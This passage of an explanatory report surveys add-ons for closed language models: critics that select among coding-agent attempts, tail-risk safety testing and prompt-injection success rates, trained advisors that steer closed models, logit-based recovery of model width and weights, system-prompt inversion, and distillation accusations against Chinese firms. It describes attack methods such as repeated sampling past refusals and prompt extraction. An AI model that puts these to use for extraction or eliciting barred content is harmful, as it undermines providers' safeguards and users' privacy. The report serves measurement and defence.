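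Searching sentence by sentence can make a correct solution more likely. Suppose a solution needs four correct sentences in a row, and the model gets each one right a third of the time if the earlier ones are right. A complete sample is then correct once in 81 tries, and a set of five contains a correct one 6% of the time. If the program instead draws five versions of each sentence, and a perfect selector keeps a correct one whenever there is one, the chance rises to 57% with the same 20 sentences generated. Real selectors make mistakes, but this is presumably why the full search did better than picking among finished answers.

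In an appendix, Sun and colleagues report a toxicity test on ToxiGen in which a selector roughly halved the share of Mixtral's outputs that an automatic classifier rated toxic, from 41.9% to 20.6%. Mixtral already wrote acceptable text more than half of the time, so the selector had plenty to choose from. As with IPA, this is weak evidence that a selector could raise toxicity, since a model with strong refusal training might produce hardly any toxic candidates.

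### Selectors for newer closed models

Developers now use selectors to pick among attempts by coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands until it marks the task as finished. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with automatic tests that check whether a solution works.

In April 2025, the makers of the coding agent OpenHands ran it with Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to five times per problem. They discarded solutions that failed certain tests. A selector with 32 billion parameters, which they call a critic, then chose among the rest. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that the share of problems solved rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. Some of this gain may come from the test filter rather than the critic.

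In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller successor, a critic with 4 billion parameters, on about 150,000 pieces of work from real users' sessions. They knew for only 4% of these pieces how much of the agent's code had survived into the finished project. They therefore also had a language model label every piece for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user, and trained the critic to predict these labels as well.

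In the test, the critic chose among eight attempts per problem, four each by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A selector can make a difference only when some attempts succeed and others fail, which happened on 148 of the 500 problems. The critic picked a working solution for 73.8% of these, compared with 57.9% for a random pick. Across all 500 problems, the gain is a little under five percentage points.

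A poor critic can do worse than chance. Wang and colleagues trained one critic only on benchmark data, and it chose a working solution 45.6% of the time, 12 points below a random pick. Another, trained on real outcomes but without the 24 labels, beat chance by 7.0 points when choosing among four Sonnet attempts but did 8.1 points worse than chance with Opus. The fully trained critic beat chance on both models, by 3.9 and 2.6 points. A critic tuned to one closed model therefore may not suit another, even one from the same provider.

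Selection also doesn't have to multiply the user's costs. When Wang and colleagues accepted the first attempt that their critic scored above a threshold, they used 1.35 attempts on average and still beat a random pick by 17.7 points. They have published the critic for anyone to download. Their impact statement lists bias, over-reliance on the scores and poor transfer as risks, but not the deliberate steering towards harmful output that Sun and colleagues warned of.

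### Rare outputs in safety tests

The arithmetic of choosing among several samples also applies to output that a provider wants to prevent. A safety test that samples each request once may miss harmful output that a user who draws 15 samples would get fairly often. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies the same formula to harmful output and reports that tests which look only at a model's most likely answer systematically underestimate the risk, and that they do so by more for more capable models.

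Even after a long run of refusals, there can be a substantial risk that repeated sampling will produce a compliant answer. Suppose a provider sends its model the same barred request 300 times and the model refuses every time. A model that complied 1% of the time would pass this test about one time in twenty, so the provider can be reasonably confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%. At that rate, 15 samples would include at least one compliant answer 14% of the time. To show with the same confidence that 15 samples carry less than a 1% risk, the provider would need about 4,500 refusals in a row for this one request.

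Providers hold the model's weights, so they can estimate the rate of rare harmful answers with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrects the count mathematically. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

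An average over many requests can't replace these measurements. Suppose a model complies with 1% of barred requests on average. If every request has a 1% chance, 15 samples raise the figure to 14%. If instead one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, it stays at 1%. Real systems seem to lie between these extremes, judging by tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In the test results that Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes, a single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. Independent attempts with equal chances would have given 38%. Older figures in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* show a wider gap: 4.7% for one attempt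 and 63% for a hundred, where the formula predicts over 99%. (An attacker can also vary the attack between attempts, so these are not quite repeated samples of one request.)

Providers also have to consider requests they never tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test request's "elicitation probability", the chance that one sample shows the unwanted behaviour. They fit a line to the ten highest values, on a suitable scale, and extend it to estimate the highest probability among many more requests. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed. In their tests, they assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, but they acknowledge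 that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

Few providers publish enough for outsiders to check any of this. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares developers' reporting on prompt injection for their spring 2026 models. Anthropic gave success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no such test for Gemini 3.

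## Add-ons that write instructions for the closed model

A controller adds guidance to the closed model's input to change what the model is likely to write, whereas a selector can only choose from what the model has already written. If x is the user's question, g is the controller's guidance and y is a possible answer, the closed model's probability of giving that answer is p_closed(y | x, g) instead of p_closed(y | x).

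Giving a closed model a hint can work much better than selecting among its answers. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, even a perfect selector with 15 samples finds a correct answer only about 14% of the time. If a hint raises the model's success rate to 20%, a single request with the hint is more likely to succeed than all 15 samples without it.

### How Matryoshka trains its controller

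Li and colleagues' controller, a small Llama 3 model, writes different guidance for each kind of task. It breaks a mathematics problem into smaller questions, writes a plan for an errand in the simulated household, and summarises a user's history for a personalised task.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Matryoshka Pilot*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference, treat the closed model as an environment in which the controller acts. The controller's only possible action is to write text, and it learns from what the closed model does next. One round of training has four steps:

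1. The controller writes several pieces of guidance for the same task.
2. The closed model attempts the task with each of them.
3. A program scores the attempts, for example by checking whether the answer is right or the errand is finished.
4. The program pairs guidance that scored well with guidance that scored badly, and the training algorithm makes the controller more likely to write the first kind.

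The next round starts from the improved controller, which produces new guidance and so new pairs.

For the fourth step, Li and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training a language model on pairs of better and worse texts. If g⁺ is the guidance that worked and g⁻ the guidance that didn't, training reduces

loss = −log σ( β log [π(g⁺) / π_ref(g⁺)] − β log [π(g⁻) / π_ref(g⁻)] ).

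Here π(g) is the controller's current probability of writing a piece of guidance g, and π_ref(g) is the same probability for an earlier copy of the controller. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the controller becomes more likely than its earlier copy to write g⁺, or less likely to write g⁻. With β = 1, doubling the probability of g⁺ and halving that of g⁻ raises σ from 0.5 to 0.8. A larger β lets the controller satisfy the objective with smaller changes, which keeps it closer to its earlier copy.

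The controller computes every probability in the formula, and the user has its weights. The closed model affects training only by determining which guidance counts as g⁺ and which as g⁻, which requires only its finished text.

### How much of the gain comes from training

A controller may help because it has learned what works with a particular closed model, or because the closed model does better when any competent assistant has prepared the task. Li and colleagues' 2024 preprint includes results with an untrained controller, which help to separate these explanations.

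| Task | Comparison without a controller | Untrained controller | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household errands | – | 81.34% | 95.52% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.864 (best rival method) | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Film tagging (LaMP-2M), gemini-1.5-flash | 0.368 | 0.505 | 0.504 |

Training clearly mattered for the household tasks. The two percentages correspond to 109 and 128 of the 134 tasks in the usual test set.

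On GSM8K, about two thirds of the lead over the best rival method existed before the controller had any training. The remaining 1.5 points would be about 20 problems on the full test set of 1,319, and could be partly luck.

The film-tagging result comes from a transfer test, in which Li and colleagues attached an existing controller to a different closed model, gemini-1.5-flash. The task is to guess which tag a particular user would give a film. The score rose by more than a third, but an untrained Llama did just as well, so the controller's training explains none of the gain. Any reasonable summary of the user's earlier tags would probably have helped Gemini. Training did help Gemini on two other personalised tasks, predicting a user's star ratings and writing headlines in a journalist's style, so some of what the controller learned seems to transfer.

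### Learning to advise from scores alone

Researchers have since built similar tools for much newer closed models. Most call the small model an advisor, while *ExecTune* (2026) calls it a guide model.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removed two requirements of Matryoshka, whose controller first had to imitate guidance from stronger models and had to write in a format suited to the task. The same was true of the small model in an earlier method, Directional Stimulus Prompting (2023), which wrote hints such as a list of keywords for a summary. Asawa and colleagues start with an ordinary open-weight model, usually a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, and don't restrict the advice it writes.

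The advisor learns by reinforcement learning. For each task it writes a group of eight pieces of advice, the closed model makes an attempt with each, and a program scores the attempts. The training algorithm, GRPO, then gives each piece of advice an "advantage":

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The advice used in the two successes gets an advantage of about +1.7, the advice used in the six failures gets about −0.6, and training makes advice like the first two more likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the task doesn't change the advisor. For this reason, Asawa and colleagues removed from one training set the problems that the closed model never solved in five tries, which left 56 out of 100.

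One experiment by Asawa and colleagues shows that an advisor can learn users' preferences from a score alone. Five named users each wanted reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words, but neither the advisor nor the closed model was told the lengths. A review of exactly the right length scored 1, and one twice as long scored 0.5. For a user who wanted ten words about *Frankenstein*, the untrained advisor invented a preference for detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it recommended "about 8-10 words". GPT-4o mini averaged 0.94 with the trained advisor, higher than when its prompt contained every user's preferences, perhaps because the advisor sends only the relevant one.

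A trained Qwen advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. As with selectors, anyone who has the large model's weights can get better results by retraining them than by using an advisor. In a test with an open-weight model in place of the closed one, advice raised a translation score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the model directly with reinforcement learning raised it to 42.4.

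### Moving an advisor to a stronger model

Asawa and colleagues estimate that training an advisor directly with a model such as GPT-5 would cost thousands of dollars. With 200 examples, 20 passes over the data and eight attempts per example on each pass, training requires 32,000 requests to the closed model. They instead trained their advisors with cheaper models and then attached them, unchanged, to stronger ones.

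| Task and measure | Trained with | Moved to | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity to a human version | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang, same measure | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Software repairs, average steps (fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
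| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Review length, score from 0 to 1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.433 | 0.836 |

All six moves helped, including three between different companies' models. The gains varied widely, mainly with how much room the stronger model had to improve. In translating Kalamang, a language with very few written texts, the advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5 scored 46.2 without help and gained only 1.6 points. Review lengths are different because no model, however capable, can predict what a stranger wants.

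The tax result is the most striking but also the least certain. The test had only 25 questions, so the gain amounts to between four and five more correct answers. GPT-5.2 also got a second attempt that it didn't have when it worked alone, because on this task the closed model drafts an answer and then revises it after reading the advisor's comments. A second attempt doesn't always help, though. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0% when an untrained advisor commented on its drafts, but rose to 76.8% with a trained advisor.

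On software repairs, the trained advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by about 17%. The abstract gives 24.6%, but that figure matches the reduction for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 19.1 steps to 14.4. An untrained advisor cut Flash's steps further, to 13.7, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought that share back to 61.2% and kept most of the reduction in steps.

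### Advisors for agents

In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained advisors directly on recent closed models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The closed models worked as agents, which complete a task over many turns by calling tools such as a flight-booking system. Before each turn, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 advisor read the conversation so far and either wrote advice or added nothing.

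The method adds a second source of learning to GRPO. A score for the whole task doesn't show which of a dozen pieces of advice caused the problem, so another model reviews each imperfect attempt and proposes corrections. Many of these corrections make no difference. Suppose an agent always searches for flights correctly but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when it books. The reviewer may suggest better advice for both stages, but only the booking advice can prevent a failure. Training the advisor on the search correction may even do harm, because the same weights produce all of its advice.

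Agrawal and colleagues therefore filter the corrections. The advisor calculates how predictable the closed model's recorded response is with and without the advice the advisor gave. If the advice makes little difference, the training program drops the correction. The filter uses the advisor's own probabilities instead of the closed model's, so it works with black-box access and needs no extra requests.

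They tested the advisors on 320 tasks from BFCL-v3, a benchmark for the use of tools over several turns.

| Set-up | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3 advisor | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| A second copy of the closed model as advisor | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 advisor trained with GRPO only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Same, plus all proposed corrections | 62.7% | 59.7% |
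| Same, plus an equally large random selection of corrections | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| Same, plus the filtered corrections (AdviSD) | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Unlike in the film-tagging test, training accounts for the whole gain here, because the untrained advisor made both models slightly worse. The trained advisor also helped more than a second copy of the closed model did, though the closed model is presumably far larger. Giving useful advice to a model therefore seems to be a separate skill that general ability does not guarantee. On one set of telecom support tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 7.9 points when it took advice from another copy of itself.

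The advisors also raised scores on four benchmarks they hadn't trained on, by an average of 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.6 with Claude. Agrawal and colleagues then swapped the two advisors, so that each advised the other's model. Each beat a swapped advisor trained only with GRPO, by 3.1 points, but did worse than the advisor trained for that model. Asawa and colleagues likewise found that an advisor helps most with the model it learned on.

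The latest work relies even less on the closed model during training. *RLPE* (2026) trained a prompt-writing model using only gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and its prompts also improved the performance of models six times larger and models from other families. On a logic benchmark not used in training, the *RLPE* prompts were about as good as those written by Claude Opus 5. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), the training procedure takes a failed attempt, identifies which strategy and advice would have made the large model succeed, and trains an advisor model on them.

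### Why controllers matter most for misuse

A controller needs less access from the provider than any other add-on. It doesn't need token probabilities and can work with a single request and answer, so a provider can't block it by restricting the API without also blocking ordinary customers.

The add-on's guidance can also pass for a normal request. Agrawal and colleagues append it to the user's latest message, so the provider receives it as part of the customer's text. A sentence asking for a ten-word review looks the same whether a person or a trained model wrote it. But the provider's filters can scan this guidance, whereas a shift in token probabilities happens on the user's computer, where the provider can't see it.

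A provider can notice the training of an add-on more easily than its use. Each of Agrawal and colleagues' BFCL-v3 training runs involved 12,800 complete attempts by the closed model, each many requests long. A controller trained on a different model, as with IPA's stand-in, leaves no such record with the provider of the model it later steers. Transfer between models is therefore the result most relevant to misuse, but so far the evidence for it comes from harmless tasks, where the closed model did not refuse and lacked only some information or a good plan. Getting past refusals is a different problem, because providers train their models to refuse in different ways, and an advisor that has learned what helps one model may have learned little about what another will refuse.

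The training method also limits what a controller can learn. Both DPO and GRPO learn from differences between attempts, so a controller gets no signal from a closed model that refuses every time. The closed model can also ignore advice. When Asawa and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an advisor trained only on review lengths, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems hardly changed. They expect stronger models to be better at ignoring irrelevant advice, but a model that does so may still follow harmful advice.

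Li, Asawa, Agrawal and their colleagues did not test whether a trained controller can get barred content out of a closed model, so their results don't show whether it can. Li and colleagues warned of misuse, while Asawa and colleagues, whose advisor models steer much stronger models, wrote that their work had no social consequences they needed to highlight.

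## What can be extracted through a closed model's outputs

The text and token probabilities a closed model returns can reveal hidden information, such as the model's dimensions or the instructions a business places before its customers' messages. People can also use these outputs to train another model to behave like the original. Researchers have measured leaks of hidden information in repeatable experiments, but nearly all the figures for large-scale copying come from companies and governments that object to it.

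### Why logits reveal a model's width

A language model computes its logits in two stages. Its many layers first turn the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden state s, where d is the model's width. A final layer then multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W s.

A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

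Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three words, a width of one, and a final layer W = (2, 1, −1). A hidden state of 1 gives the logits (2, 1, −1), and a hidden state of 3 gives (6, 3, −3). The logits lie on the same line for any text. With a width of two they would lie on a plane, and with a width of d they lie in a d-dimensional space.

Anyone who can see full logits can therefore find the model's width, d, by counting. They send the model many texts and check how many of the resulting lists of logits are independent, meaning that no combination of the other lists reproduces them. The count rises with each new text until it reaches d, then stops. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six models whose widths were already public. Their estimates for five of them were off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead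 of 768, and on closer inspection they found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

An outsider can also recover the final layer W from the same lists of logits, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. They get WG, where G is an invertible d × d matrix that they can't determine from the outputs. A model with final layer WG and hidden state G⁻¹s produces exactly the same logits as one with W and s, because (WG)(G⁻¹s) = Ws.

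### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features over many requests to reconstruct the full logits. With OpenAI's permission, they tested the method on five models the company was selling in January 2024.

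| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths, which makes them the best-verified figures on extraction from a closed model. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers chose not to extract the final layer of the three models with estimated costs, to keep the weights secure.

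Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), working at the same time, published a width for GPT-3.5 anyway in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 independent ones. They concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only inflate the count. The first reason is weak, since the width of OpenAI's own babbage-002 is 1,536, which is not a power of two. From their estimate of 4,096, they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, as open models of that width usually do.

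A stolen final layer is of little use by itself. In the LLaMA model above, it would hold about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it, because those layers aren't linear, and they expected the theft to have no immediate practical consequences. They left open whether attacks like theirs threaten a provider more than ordinary distillation does.

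Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak is also useful to customers. Each model's logits lie in a different space, which works as a signature. An auditor could use it to catch a company that sells someone else's open-weight model as its own, or to detect that a provider has changed a model without announcing it. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

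### How the leak changed after 2024

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made the attack harder or more expensive. The attack costs about a tenth as much for someone who can adjust token scores and see log probabilities together. Without log probabilities it still works in principle, because a customer can adjust the scores and see which token the model returns. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that mapping the whole output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with log probabilities and $16,000 without. With a published map, anyone could work out a full set of 100,000 probabilities from about 4,000 values, which cuts the requests per set from 20,000 or more to about 800.

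This gives providers a reason unrelated to steering to withhold log probabilities, and may explain why OpenAI and Google have restricted them on their newest models.

A model can leak its logits even when customers see only the tokens it chooses. In exact arithmetic, the logits (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) give identical probabilities because only the difference between the two numbers matters, so an outsider should not be able to tell them apart. But computers round numbers, and they round large ones more coarsely than small ones. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that this rounding can change which token the model chooses after a customer adjusts the logits, and that the chosen tokens alone are enough to work out the original logits. The method succeeded on all 128 test inputs with a small Qwen model in each of three widely used open-source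 serving programs. In another experiment, they recovered the final layer of a very small model, up to a change of coordinates, from its chosen tokens alone.

Chen and Gong ran these tests on public models, and for their main result they assume that a service always picks the top token and computes the same scores each time. A commercial service may not compute the same scores each time. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API returned slightly different probabilities when they repeated a request, though they also found a way to correct for this. A provider can also block this method by no longer letting customers adjust token scores.

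### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Businesses can give a closed model hidden instructions, called a system prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model to reconstruct the hidden text from token probabilities.

A model's probabilities for the next word depend very slightly on nearly every word before it. Morris and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word near the start of each with a synonym, and compared the model's probabilities before and after. Small differences remained even far from the replaced word. Much of the information about earlier words is in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which hardly affect what the model writes.

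The inverter, the model that reconstructs prompts, has 222 million parameters. To train it, the researchers gave an open-weight Llama 2 model about two million instructions, recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 possible next tokens, and taught the inverter to produce each instruction from those probabilities. Like an add-on, it works outside the large model, but it reads the output instead of changing it. With the plain version of Llama 2, it reconstructed 27% of unseen prompts word for word.

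*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with an inverter that reads the probabilities at many points in the reply, because a model may not use one part of its prompt until several words in. It uses the discovery about width to reduce the number of values needed at each step. Since a few thousand values determine all the others, the method would need only about 4,600 log probabilities per step for GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of 100,277, and could read 21 steps with fewer log probabilities than the older method needed for one.

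The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly. The inverters were trained on prompts like those in the first column, but not on the kinds of prompts in the other two.

| Model and method | General instructions | Programming tasks | Conversation openers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, asking the model to reveal its prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Morris and colleagues' inverter | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
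| Llama 2 Chat, an inverter that reads only text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues' inverter | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, Nazir and colleagues' inverter | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

With more steps, Nazir and colleagues' inverter reached 51.1%, 60.5% and 13.0% on Llama 2 Chat. The figures for Llama 3 were lower, so newer models may be harder to invert. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 3 had more thorough safety and instruction training, but they call these results preliminary.

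A reconstructed prompt can reveal the secret even if it doesn't match the original exactly. On programming tasks, Morris and colleagues' inverter recovered only 8.2% of prompts exactly, but its reconstructions scored 74 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the originals. However, Morris and colleagues capped the prompts at 64 tokens, or a few dozen words, and a business's system prompt can run to many pages.

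Withholding probabilities alone doesn't prevent inversion, as the text-only row shows. On general instructions, that method did almost as well on Llama 2 Chat as Morris and colleagues' inverter, which had the full probabilities. Researchers have kept working on text-only methods while access to probabilities has narrowed. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) covers two situations. In one, someone who handles the last stage of a shared computation tries to recover another user's prompt from a single reply. In the other, a customer of a web service can send many queries and compare the replies to recover the system prompt. *PTP* (2026) trains a model on text in reverse order, so that it learns to predict each token from those that follow it and can work backward from a reply to generate a prompt.

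Many prompts can lead to the same reply. "Bogotá" could answer a question about Colombia's capital or about its largest city. The formal definition in *PTP* counts any prompt that could have produced the reply as a solution, which is a weaker standard than finding the one that did. A long reply or several replies to different questions can narrow the possibilities. An inverter given only one short reply may produce a convincing prompt that isn't the one actually used.

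### Text memorised in training

A model can also reveal passages it memorised from its training data. Training text is in one respect harder to recover than a prompt, because the prompt affects every word of the reply, whereas a training passage has left only a trace in the weights. The inverter from Morris and colleagues has to separate the prompt from such traces. They cite work from 2022 that used similar techniques to recover memorised text from language models.

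Extracting training data differs from membership inference, which tries to determine only whether a given passage was in the training data. Even that information can be harmful. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns that the neighbour has the disease.

An outsider needs the original to confirm that a model has revealed a real passage. A long word-for-word match with a document on the web is strong evidence, since a model is unlikely to produce one by chance. For private records, the outsider usually has no original to compare against.

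This is also an obstacle to the misuse Li and colleagues feared, extracting sensitive information with a controller. A controller learns from scored attempts, but no program can score whether an attempt revealed a secret if the user doesn't already know the secret. The inverters avoid this problem because the researchers chose the training prompts themselves, so they knew the right answers.

### Copying a model's behaviour

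Distillation trains a model on the answers that the original model's provider sells, so it doesn't require a leak. Lu and colleagues did this on a small scale when they trained IPA's stand-in on $28.59 worth of GPT-3's answers to one narrow task. A company that wants to build a rival to the original uses far more answers on far more subjects.

Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation traditionally meant training a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. The term now also covers training on a closed model's finished answers or written-out reasoning, and using closed models to grade a student's work during reinforcement learning. A provider that withholds token probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

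In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
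|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, rewording of politically sensitive answers |

Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

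All of these counts are Anthropic's own. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, signs of the infrastructure they used and details attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It adds that in some cases unnamed industry partners had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic published no request logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or the totals. The requests are particularly hard to classify because the resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests and, as Anthropic concedes, a typical prompt from these campaigns may look harmless on its own. Anthropic recognises distillation by large volumes of repetitive requests about a few valuable skills. Training an add-on looks similar on a smaller scale, since it sends a closed model thousands of attempts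 at the same kind of task.

Anthropic also has a stake in these claims, because it competes with the three companies and supports American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Its post presents the campaigns as a further argument for those restrictions. These interests make independent confirmation of the figures more important, though they don't make the figures wrong.

Other American developers made similar accusations that month. Lawfare reported that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' output. Complaints from three competitors make it more likely that the practice occurred, but they don't confirm any one company's count.

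### The American advisory and China's reply

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies wrote that the companies had done this over millions of requests since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

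The advisory is more specific than earlier accusations about which models each company used. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. According to Help Net Security's summary of the findings, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

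The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or their dates may be imprecise. Their list for Moonshot includes the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can run without an account. Training on its outputs may be distillation, but it isn't evidence of unauthorised access to a closed model.

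The agencies' totals are also too vague to compare with Anthropic's. "Billions of tokens" could mean two billion or several hundred billion, and Anthropic counts exchanges, which vary in length. It is also unclear how independent the two accounts are, because the agencies may have relied partly on information from the providers.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that AI companies use worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson also said American companies' own reports show that they distill Chinese models extensively, and accused Washington of a double standard. China's Foreign Ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level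 technological self-reliance", AP reported in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

In its statement, the Commerce Ministry doesn't discuss any of the six companies or deny that they trained on American models' outputs. It mostly defends the practice as normal. Its counter-accusation doesn't name any American company or report. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to Bloomberg's *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

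### How much distillation contributes to rival models

Chinese companies probably distilled American models on some scale, but there is much less evidence about how much their own models improved as a result.

The American agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development rather than a supplement. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the distilled data would have cost. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security similarly argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

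Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, replies that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to a model's ability. His best evidence is that Anthropic's own figures show only 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, against 13 million for MiniMax. If distillation were the main source of ability, one would expect DeepSeek to have the higher count. He suggests that DeepSeek's use of Claude may have been closer to ordinary industry practice, and cites Elon Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models and that Musk's company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's.

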